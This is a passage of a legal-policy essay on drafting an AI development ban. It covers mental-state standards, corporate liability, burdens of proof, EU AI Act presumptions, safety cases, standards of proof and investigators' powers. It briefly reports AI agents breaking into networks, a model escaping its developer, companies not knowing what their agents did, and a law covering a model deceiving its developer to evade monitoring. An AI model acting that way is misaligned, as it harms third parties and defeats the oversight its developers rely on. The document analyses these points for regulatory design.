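An AI statute could follow the British approach and specify who would be doing the modifying. It might cover any model that five qualified engineers could bring over the threshold within two weeks, using public software and at most 10²¹ operations (about seven hours on 100 H100s). Government testers could then attempt the modification themselves, and make the same changes to a weaker model to check that the ability did not come from the changes alone.

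The British Act also protects people who didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, that their imitation gun was convertible. An AI law would need a similar defence for a hospital that bought a model to summarise patients' notes and had no reason to suspect that it could be converted into a prohibited one. The developer could claim this defence only if it had checked whether the model could be converted.

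### One training run under five mental elements

Suppose a company trains a model under the 25-network limit. Before the run, seven of its ten forecasters expect the model to stay within the limit and three expect it to go over. A memo to the chief executive combines their views into a 30% chance of going over. She approves the run, and tests after training show that the model gets into 31 networks.

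| Mental element required | Is the company guilty of training the model? | Evidence that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No, because it did not want to cross the line | A plan that sets 30 networks as the target |
| Knowledge | No, because 30% is far from certainty | A later forecast of 95%, or an email cancelling a test to avoid seeing the result |
| Recklessness | Perhaps, because the chief executive knew of the risk and went ahead | An unanswered warning on day 40, or records of careful tests throughout the run |
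| Negligence | Probably, if a careful developer would have foreseen the result and prevented it | Proof that the company forecast and tested as well as its most careful rivals |
| Strict liability | Yes | Only proof that the test was wrong or the company did not train the model |

A law that requires proof of purpose is the hardest to enforce, because a company can pursue general ability and sincerely say that it never wanted any particular skill. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball could avoid this problem, because it defines frontier AI research partly by its "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Since the aim need only be foreseeable, a court could consider what the work was likely to produce as well as what the company wrote in its plans.

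Knowledge normally requires awareness that a fact is true or that a result is practically certain. Under the rule of wilful blindness, American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Being too busy to run a test does not meet that standard. The cancelled test in the table would be evidence of wilful blindness, but the prosecutor would also need to prove what the person who cancelled it expected it to show.

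The 30% forecast proves that the company knew of a risk, but recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. If the company tested a saved copy every ten days and had promised to stop at 20 networks, a jury might accept that it ran the risk responsibly. If an engineer wrote on day 40 that the score had reached 18 and was rising fast, and managers carried on without another test, a conviction looks likely. Jurors should be cautious about the three pessimistic forecasters, because someone at a large company will nearly always have predicted what happened. It would help to know how often the three had been right before and whether managers had a good reason to believe the other seven.

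If a company trains ten models and each has an independent 10% chance of exceeding the legal limit, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A court that considers each training run separately might find none of them reckless. To avoid that result, legislators could cap the total risk a developer may take in a year.

If the memo never reached the chief executive and she didn't know about the risk, she could not have consciously disregarded it, so she was not reckless. She may still have been negligent if she ran a company where such memos got lost. The manager who held the memo back might have been reckless.

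ControlAI's draft uses the phrase "reckless disregard" but defines it more broadly than English courts usually define recklessness. In R v G (2003), the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had not realised that burning newspapers behind a shop might set fire to the building. Under the draft, a person shows reckless disregard if they "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk and a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have given it. This is close to negligence, and individuals could face life imprisonment for it. The court would also have to consider whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results. It would give no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists rather than to prevent one.

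The points above concern training the model. Once the company has read the test results, it knows what kind of model it has. If possessing such a model without permission is also an offence, even a law that requires knowledge would apply from that day if the company keeps it. Proving unlawful possession takes little more than a test report, the date managers received it, and a server log.

### The objection to punishing recklessness

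The prison terms in S. 5493 seem not to apply to an ordinary engineer who follows instructions, since Tom's Guide says they cover only "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". Reason objects that the bill, which bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, would impose criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Recklessness is an established basis for prison sentences. Many American states use it to define manslaughter, and in Counterman v. Colorado (2023) the Supreme Court accepted it for criminal threats, despite its concern about discouraging lawful speech. The objection to imprisoning people for recklessness is stronger when the law also defines the forbidden system by risk. Under the broadest reading of the bill, an executive could go to prison for disregarding a risk that a model had a trait that "could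 lead to" something else. If the bill used a closed list of traits or a numerical limit, the only uncertainty would be whether the model had a listed trait or crossed the limit, and the executive could reduce that uncertainty by ordering more tests.

A law limited to intentional violations would let the company in the example go unpunished however many warnings it ignored. It would also give executives a reason not to ask for forecasts. Recklessness therefore seems a sensible minimum state of mind for a prison sentence, as long as the threshold is precise.

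### Should good faith matter at all?

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández goes further and calls strict liability for dangerous precursors essential. In the example, nobody would have to search the chief executive's emails for evidence of her intent. The company also could not plead good faith, so it would have a reason to stay well below the limit.

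Her precedents support less than she claims. She points out that European companies can be fined for poor data security even if no breach has occurred, but the EU's highest court held in Deutsche Wohnen (2023) that such fines require an intentional or negligent infringement. She also cites European product liability, which is strict in that a manufacturer pays even if it took every possible care, but it compensates people whom a defective product has already harmed. Her remaining example, export control, does cover conduct before any harm, though only its civil penalties impose strict liability.

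American courts are reluctant to read strict liability into a law with long prison terms. In Staples v. United States (1994), Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. He said it had never done so while he owned it, but he faced up to ten years in prison for having an unregistered machine gun. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew the rifle had the features that made it a machine gun, partly because so many Americans own guns lawfully and partly because the penalty was so severe. AI models are also common and mostly lawful, and S. 5493 would allow twice the prison term.

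Prosecutors would answer with *United States v. Freed* (1971), where the Court did not require proof that the owner of hand grenades knew they were unregistered. Anyone who has a grenade expects the law to regulate it. A company that spends a billion dollars on a model and publishes reports about its catastrophic risks is arguably in the same position. But Freed knew he had grenades, whereas the company in the example did not know its model had crossed the legal threshold. Congress could still impose strict criminal liability by saying so clearly, since *Staples* interpreted a statute that did not mention a mental element.

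Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", drugs chemically similar to banned substances. In McFadden v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove his knowledge by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he couldn't name it, or that he knew the features that brought it under the law, even if he had never heard of the statute. If an AI law required knowledge, an executive who knew that a model had got into 31 official networks could not defend herself by saying she thought the limit was 40. A message telling staff to hide the model from inspectors could show that she knew it was illegal, even if she had never seen a score.

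It is probably best to impose civil fines and orders to stop under strict liability, without proof of intent or fault, and to reserve prison for people who were at least reckless. Illinois's bill would instead protect developers from liability, even for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people, if they had published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

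### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the state of mind of people who work for it. In American federal courts, a company is generally guilty of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a team leader knowingly trains an illegal model to win a bonus and impress customers, the company is guilty even if its written policy forbade the training run. English law traditionally attributed to a company only the guilt of the few people who direct it, which made large firms hard to convict. Since 2023, it has also attributed economic crimes by senior managers to their companies.

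Cases are harder when no single employee knows enough. Suppose one engineer knows that the model got into 31 networks but thinks the test was unofficial, and a lawyer knows that such tests count but has not seen the score. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing whatever its employees knew between them. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports.

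This idea of collective knowledge remains disputed. Another federal appeals court rejected it in 2010, in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, because combining what innocent employees separately know can make a company guilty when their only fault was failing to talk to each other. That reasoning seems right for serious crimes. Drafters can address the problem more directly by requiring developers to send every test result above a warning level to a named executive within, say, 24 hours. A prosecutor could then show either that the executive knew about the result or that the company broke the reporting rule.

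The leading case on executives' personal liability is United States v. Park (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse after warning him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and he said he had left the matter to dependable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Being powerless to prevent the violation would have been a defence.

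The same rule would suit an AI company's duties to test and report, since the chief executive can hire more testers. It would be much harder to defend if a violation carried a 20-year sentence. ControlAI's draft comes close to combining such a rule with such a sentence, as it treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it. An individual could defend himself by showing, among other things, that he did not intend to take part and could not reasonably have known that he was doing so.

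### Nuclear and biological weapons offences

The sponsors' comparison of S. 5493 with nuclear weapons law is accurate for the federal offence of taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, which also has a maximum sentence of 20 years. The main nuclear weapons offence has a harsher sentence of at least 25 years for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon, makes or possesses one, or attempts or conspires to do any of these. But that offence requires knowledge, while S. 5493 requires only recklessness.

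Biological weapons law may be a better model because work on dangerous germs, like AI research, can be useful. The federal statutes set several levels of offense, and only the most serious requires proof of a hostile purpose. Someone who knowingly develops or possesses a germ for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Knowingly possessing a germ of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years. Knowingly possessing certain listed germs without registration carries up to five.

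An AI law could likewise reserve its longest sentences for people who set out to build a forbidden system, with a lesser offence for keeping one without a good reason and a still lesser one for failing to register. Such a law would give outside testers a justification for possessing the model, which S. 5493 does not clearly provide. The analogy fails in one respect, because a developer may learn what it has made only after making it, while a laboratory usually orders anthrax by name.

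### When a company crosses the line by accident

Laboratories sometimes find a dangerous germ by accident, for instance in a patient's blood sample. Under US regulations, a diagnostic laboratory that identifies a listed germ this way doesn't need to have registered beforehand, but it must keep the sample secure, report it, and normally destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. It must report the most dangerous germs immediately.

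A developer whose tests show that a model has an illegal ability could have similar duties. It would have to stop training and using the model at once, tell the regulator within a day, and move every copy of the weights to computers with no outside connection. It could not delete the weights until the regulator agreed, because officials may need to repeat the test or find out how the ability arose. A developer that did all this would be safe from prosecution for training and possessing the model. Breaching any of these duties would be an offence that is easy to prove from dates and access records.

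The exemption must not protect companies that only pretend a crossing was accidental. A company could file its forecast with the regulator before each run and lose the protection if the forecast put the chance of crossing above, say, 10%. This would give companies a reason to make their forecasts too low, so the regulator should compare forecasts with results over time. The protection should also depend on regular tests during the run, so that a company could not train for six months without testing and then claim the result was unexpected.

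Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement, in the version from If Anyone Builds It, would give each country a domestic agency with secure facilities for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that fall within restricted research. The agency would pass the reports to an international research division. Penalties for forbidden research would be proportionate to its severity, and a note suggests that states might treat deliberately seeking to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity.

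The article sets no deadline for reporting and does not protect people who report. It also allows inspectors to interview people who have worked on restricted topics and to monitor their jobs and whereabouts. A mathematician who accidentally discovers a much cheaper way to train models might reasonably fear that reporting it would put her under surveillance for years. She also cannot destroy the discovery the way a laboratory destroys a sample, because she will still remember it. People would probably report more discoveries if the agreement barred punishment for honest reports and limited how long monitoring could last.

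## Who has to prove the violation, and to what standard?

If the state has to prove everything, a developer with something to hide does best by keeping quiet. Legislators can change that by shifting the burden of proof to the developer, though criminal law limits how far they can shift it.

Suppose the limit is again 25 practice networks out of 50, and a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Government testers work with the public version for two weeks and get it to break into 22 networks. They suspect that the model would do better with the company's own tools, and a judge who hears this evidence thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is over the limit. The company has a year of its own test results, which it has shown to nobody.

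If the state has to prove that the model is over the limit, it loses even a civil case, because a 40% probability falls short of "more likely than not".

Suppose the statute presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is over the limit unless the developer shows otherwise. The state must prove how much compute was used, and the company must then produce its test results. If skilled testers with the best tools got the model into only 15 networks, the company should win. If they got it into 31, or if the company still won't produce the results, the company loses.

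Alternatively, the statute could require a licence, much like the charters in S. 5493, for any training run above 10²⁵ operations. The state would have to prove only the size of the run and the lack of a licence. The company would lose even if its model could not break into any network, because it needed to show in a licence application that the model would be safe.

When the standard is "more likely than not", a presumption that moves the burden of proof to the company changes the result only if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. If the company hands over everything and the judge still sees a 40% chance of a violation, the company has rebutted the presumption, because the model is 60% likely to be legal. The presumption mainly gives the company a reason to produce its evidence. Legislators who want to stop doubtful models must also make the presumption harder to rebut, for instance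 by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, an American standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones.

Violations of a licensing rule are the easiest for the state to prove, but such a rule also restricts the largest number of harmless models. English law makes the state's job even easier. In R v Edwards (1975), the Court of Appeal held that a man accused of selling alcohol without a licence had to prove that he had one. That seems fair, since anyone who has a licence can produce it in minutes.

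### The European presumption

The best working example of a presumption is in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classes models with these capabilities as having systemic risk but doesn't ban them. A company that puts one on the European market must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

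The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the official text, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the deadline can arrive before training ends. With the notification, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidance, states that the company bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. If the arguments fail, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands.

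The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability and use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They make an exception for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to turn speech into text, because it does one narrow job. Above the higher threshold of 10²⁵, a company could similarly argue for an exception with test results showing that its model is well behind the leaders.

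A company generally cannot rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by pointing to safety measures, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. A filter that makes a model refuse hacking requests may reduce the risk, but the company has to show that the model would pose no systemic risk without the filter. An AI ban should follow the same rule, because the model may no longer refuse such requests if someone steals its weights.

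A company cannot delay its duties by contesting them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that if the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it must justify the decision under criteria listed in the Act. The company may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

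This procedure would need changes before it could support a ban. It compares each model with the current leaders, which makes sense in a law about the most advanced models. A ban should use a fixed level of ability, because a model that matched the leaders in 2023 may be far behind today but just as dangerous. A crude proxy is also harder to accept in a ban, because mistakes would have more serious consequences. A company that the Commission wrongly classifies has to run extra tests and write extra reports, while a company wrongly caught by a ban might have to give up its model.

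The rules are also largely untested. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. No decision on a rebuttal seems to have become public by late November, so it is unclear how much evidence counts as "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission may not designate models below the threshold soon. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had made the criteria for these designations a low priority.

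*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Relying on self-declaration is a serious weakness because the presumption starts from a compute figure that the developer supplies, so a company that understates the figure can avoid the presumption until somebody checks.

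### MIRI's presumption about aims

MIRI's draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* relies on a presumption to establish a developer's intent. Article II defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could tell from a training log that a developer was aiming for that. Under the article, therefore, development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors have to prove only that the development exceeded the limits and was not authorised.

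*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows states to respond to activities aimed at superintelligence with sabotage or even military force as a last resort, so the aim of an activity matters. The article provides no way to rebut its presumption about that aim. Read literally, it would treat a university that trained a weather model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and no permission as trying to build superintelligence.

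Under the draft treaty, the university should presumably have asked for permission. The Executive Council can approve exceptions in advance by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these may exceed the ordinary limit. Anyone who trains in secret when permission was available should have to explain why, but a presumption that could help justify a military strike should at least allow that explanation. The treaty could let the accused state rebut the presumption by opening the site and the training records to inspectors within, say, 48 hours.

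The draft sets up a licensing system for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. A developer must submit all its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run counts as approved. However, the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, and the applicant's government can appeal only against excessive delay. American drug law had a similar default from 1938, when a new drug could go on sale if officials had not objected within 60 days. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required officials to approve each drug first. The later rule is safer for dangerous AI, because an understaffed agency would otherwise approve runs without anyone reading the applications.

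The draft also tells officials how to treat doubtful applications to sell AI chips, with a "presumption of approval" for sales between member states and a "presumption of denial" for sales to non-members. Sales of chip-making equipment get no presumption of approval, even between members, and officials must assess the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors check that runs in the licensed range use only approved training methods, and treat a new method as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. A new method is a reasonable ground for asking questions, but it is weaker as proof, since the developer may have found it before the treaty took effect.

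### What a safety case has to show

To get a licence, a developer would probably submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in older industries already write them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation.

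The company's main claim would be that the planned model will stay at or below the 25-network limit. It might support this with results from smaller models, a forecast based on them, and a plan to test the model every ten days and stop at 20 networks. It would also need evidence that its testers are good at bringing out a model's abilities. The regulator would then look for the weakest part of the argument. If the conclusion depends on four independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

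*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument a developer could make for a system's safety. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The first argument is the most practical today, even though a system's failure to do something dangerous in tests is weak evidence that it can't. Developers can't use that argument for a superintelligence, which would by definition be able to cause a catastrophe.

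The usual objection is that nobody can yet prove that a very powerful system is safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, no developer could honestly complete a safety case for a superintelligence, and a licensing system that required one would in effect be a ban. But nobody can prove that a superintelligence would be dangerous either, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. Legislators who want a ban may be content with a de facto one, but they should still make it explicit, as S. 5493 does by allowing no charter for a superintelligence, so that companies don't spend years on applications that cannot succeed.

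The objection is much weaker for less capable models. A company could show that its planned model is no more capable than models that millions of people have used for years without disaster, and a regulator could reasonably accept that.

A greater danger may be that regulators accept bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". An AI company that has spent a billion dollars on chips would have an even stronger reason to assume its system is safe. The regulator should therefore pay an independent team to argue against each application.

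### Can a criminal law reverse the burden?

Congress could not simply copy the European presumption into a criminal statute, because American prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime. In Mullaney v. Wilbur (1975), Stillman Wilbur had killed a man and said that a sexual advance provoked him. Under Maine law, an intentional killing was murder unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion on sudden provocation. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process. Once the evidence raised the issue, the state had to prove there had been no such provocation.

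Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Court upheld a New York law that looked much the same. Gordon Patterson had shot a man he saw with his estranged wife. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, and let a defendant reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The Court accepted this because prosecutors still had to prove everything in the definition of murder. Justice Lewis Powell, who had written the *Mullaney* opinion, complained in dissent that a legislature could now shift the burden of proof just by rewording a statute.

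An AI statute could take either form. It could make it a crime to train a model that can get into more than 25 networks, and require the court to presume that ability from the amount of compute unless the company disproves it. That presumption would probably fail as Maine's did, because the company would have to disprove an element of the crime. Alternatively, the statute could make it a crime to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations without permission, and give the company a defence if it proves that the model cannot get into more than 25 networks. This resembles New York's law and would have a much better chance of being upheld. But Congress would have to be willing to punish the unlicensed run itself, and 20 years in prison would be hard to justify if the government had proved only that the company trained without a licence. The Court also warned in *Patterson* that the Constitution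 limits how far legislatures can redefine crimes in this way.

The law can also help prosecutors in milder ways. A judge may tell jurors that they can, but need not, infer one fact from another. In County Court of Ulster County v. Allen (1979), the Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that everyone in a car possessed the guns in it, because the evidence in that case made this more likely than not. Jurors could similarly infer that a model has a particular ability from the compute used to train it, at least until better algorithms or cheaper data made the connection unreliable. A statute can also require the defendant to produce some evidence for a defence, which prosecutors must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. A company would then need to produce some evidence, such as test results, before it could claim that its model was harmless.

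European law is more flexible. In Salabiaku v. France (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that states may use presumptions against a defendant within "reasonable limits", which depend on what is at stake for the defendant and whether he can still defend himself. Amosi Salabiaku had collected a padlocked trunk at a Paris airport, although an airline official had advised him not to take it unless he was sure it was his. It contained 10 kilograms of cannabis, and French customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for the offence. The Court found no violation, because the French courts had considered his explanation and had not applied the presumption automatically. They had also acquitted him of the more serious drug offence, which left a customs fine.

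Much more would be at stake under ControlAI's draft British bill, which provides for life imprisonment. In R v Lambert (2001), a drugs case with the same maximum sentence, most of the House of Lords judges thought a defendant who said he didn't know what was in his bag should have to raise evidence of this but not prove it. A British court would probably read the draft's defences for individuals in the same way, even if it made companies that faced only fines prove theirs.

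### How sure should officials be?

Standards of proof differ because some mistakes are worse than others. Let p be the probability that a company broke the law, L₁ the loss from wrongly finding a violation, and L₂ the loss from missing a real one. If officials act, the expected loss is the chance that the company is innocent times the loss from a wrong finding, (1 − p)L₁. If they do nothing, it is pL₂. Acting is better when:

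pL₂ > (1 − p)L₁

p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Judges generally refuse to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but this one is plausible. The threshold falls to 0.5, the ordinary civil standard, if the two mistakes are equally bad, and to 0.1 if missing a violation is nine times as bad as wrongly halting a company's work.

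The table applies these figures to two models. The model in this section has a 40% chance of being over the limit, and the earlier model has an 80% chance, based on its 11.3-hour time horizon.

| Consequence | Relative loss, wrong finding to missed violation | Probability needed | Enough at 40%? | Enough at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop order | 1 to 9 | over 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Fine | 1 to 1 | over 50% | No | Yes |
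| Prison | 10 to 1 | over 91% | No | No |

Officials could therefore order a company to stop and later decide, on the same evidence, not to fine it. These decisions would be consistent because a company can resume its work after a mistaken order, but an engineer can't get back years lost to wrongful imprisonment.

A stop order becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. Suppose a wrongful halt costs a company $3 million a day, and missing a violation would cost society $810 million. A 30-day halt would cost $90 million, so a 10% chance of a violation would justify it. A 270-day halt would cost $810 million, as much as missing a violation, so officials would need a 50% chance. A statute could let officials stop a project for a month on reasonable suspicion, and require them to go back to a judge with stronger evidence for each extension.

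Even a short order needs safeguards. If officials always acted on exactly a 10% chance of a violation, nine out of ten companies they stopped would be innocent. American courts normally require more. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Supreme Court required anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to show that they were likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Congress would therefore have to give the new department its own power to issue short orders, with a prompt hearing for the company. Police already have a comparable power, since they can arrest someone on "probable cause", which may be less than a 50% chance of guilt.

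The formula also depends on L₂, and people disagree widely about its value. L₂ should be the loss from a disaster multiplied by the chance that this particular breach causes one, since most breaches of a compute limit would not lead to a disaster. If officials instead set L₂ as the death of everyone on Earth, the probability needed would fall almost to zero, and they could close any data centre because of a rumour. Even with the correct definition, estimates of the chance that a breach causes a disaster may differ by a factor of a thousand. Choosing an estimate is a political decision, so legislators should make it in the statute and not leave it to individual officials.

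Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the standard of proof affects what people do before any case begins. A low standard deters more violators, but it also discourages harmless work by people who fear a mistaken finding. For example, a small firm might give up medical research because it couldn't survive a month's halt. The calculation above leaves out that loss.

### What anti-doping law has already tried

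For decades, sports organisations have combined strict liability, presumptions and an intermediate standard of proof. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete commits a violation if a banned substance is in his body, whatever he knew or intended. The anti-doping organisation has to prove this to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The panel presumes that an accredited laboratory tested the sample properly. An athlete can answer by showing a departure from the rules that could reasonably have caused the result, and the organisation must then prove that the departure didn't cause it. The same presumption would suit an official capability test. A company could challenge its score, but only by identifying a particular mistake.

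Strict liability in anti-doping can be hard on athletes who may be innocent. Alberto Contador won the 2010 Tour de France and then tested positive for a tiny amount of the banned drug clenbuterol. He blamed contaminated steak, while his opponents in the case suspected a blood transfusion. In 2012 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found a contaminated food supplement more likely than either. Because Contador could not prove the steak was to blame, he lost his title and received a two-year ban. Developers under strict liability would face similar cases, in which nobody can establish how a model came to have a forbidden ability.

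The Code also covers athletes whom testers cannot find. Top athletes must name an hour each day when they will be available for testing, and three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation, with a ban of up to two years. The sprinter Christian Coleman, then the 100-metre world champion, missed the Tokyo Olympics under this rule without ever failing a drug test. The anti-doping organisation had to prove only that he had broken the availability rules three times. An AI law could similarly suspend a developer's charter after three missed tests or late compute reports, regardless of what its models can do.

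Athletes accept anti-doping rules as a condition of competing, and the penalty for breaking them is exclusion from sport. AI developers could similarly accept restrictions as conditions of a charter, with suspension or loss of the charter as the penalty. Anti-doping practice does not justify imprisoning anyone on its "comfortable satisfaction" standard of proof.

The penalty for avoiding a test also has to match the penalty for failing it. An athlete who expects a four-year ban for doping would rather take a two-year ban for missing tests, so the World Anti-Doping Code punishes deliberate evasion with up to four years as well. Likewise, a developer that locks inspectors out should face a penalty at least as severe as the one for having an illegal model.

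## How can investigators obtain reliable evidence from inside an AI company?

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own work. The model weights, training logs and test results are on its servers, and its employees' messages show what managers expected. A presumption gives the company a reason to produce this material, but officials still need a way to tell whether the files are complete and genuine.

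A criminal statute would give investigators their strongest tools. If Congress passed S. 5493, federal prosecutors could demand records through a grand jury and, with probable cause, search a company's offices and servers. A regulator with subpoena power needs even less justification to start. In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records just to make sure nobody is breaking the law, provided the demand is relevant and not too broad. Until there is a ban, officials have to use weaker powers, most of which are less than a year old.

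### What European officials can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act makes it keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The provider must answer, and it remains responsible if its lawyers send an incomplete or misleading reply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

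The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Their title, "Simple request for information", could confuse a recipient. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, meaning finished products, though it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91, which covers the underlying models, does not let a company ignore a request.

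If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also do this to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (a connection through which outsiders send a model inputs and receive its outputs) or other means, including source code. Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI offering access while Anthropic was still under pressure to open its Mythos model to European institutions.

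Officials can show through an API that a model can break into a practice network, but they need logs and weights to determine how many operations the training took or whether staff use a stronger version. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules for these evaluations covered model weights and the computers that host them. The final rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

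Neither article lets officials arrive unannounced and copy a company's files, as the Commission can in competition cases. Officials must state their purpose and set a deadline, so a dishonest company learns what they are looking for before it hands anything over. The AI Office is also small, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

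A bigger gap for anyone enforcing a ban on development is that these powers apply only where the Act does. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the recent break-ins by AI agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply while a company is testing a model, but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would not apply to a company that trained a forbidden model and kept it securely in-house. A ban would need investigative powers that apply from training onward.

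On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing. Investigators cannot learn about such activity by asking a company that has not noticed it.

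### State laws, whistleblowers and invited guests

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the largest models report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a normal deadline of 72 hours.

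These laws require a company to report certain events to the state, but they do not let officials inspect a server of their choice, and they define reportable events narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. If a company's model hacked another firm during a test without hurting anyone, the company could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report.

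Employees may know things that outside investigators don't. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Engineers on the training team are the most likely to know that a run exceeded a compute limit, but this protection may not cover them, and they may have to rely on general employment law. An AI ban should protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors. Whistleblowers are especially valuable because they can tell investigators which files to ask for, but nobody can compel them to come forward.

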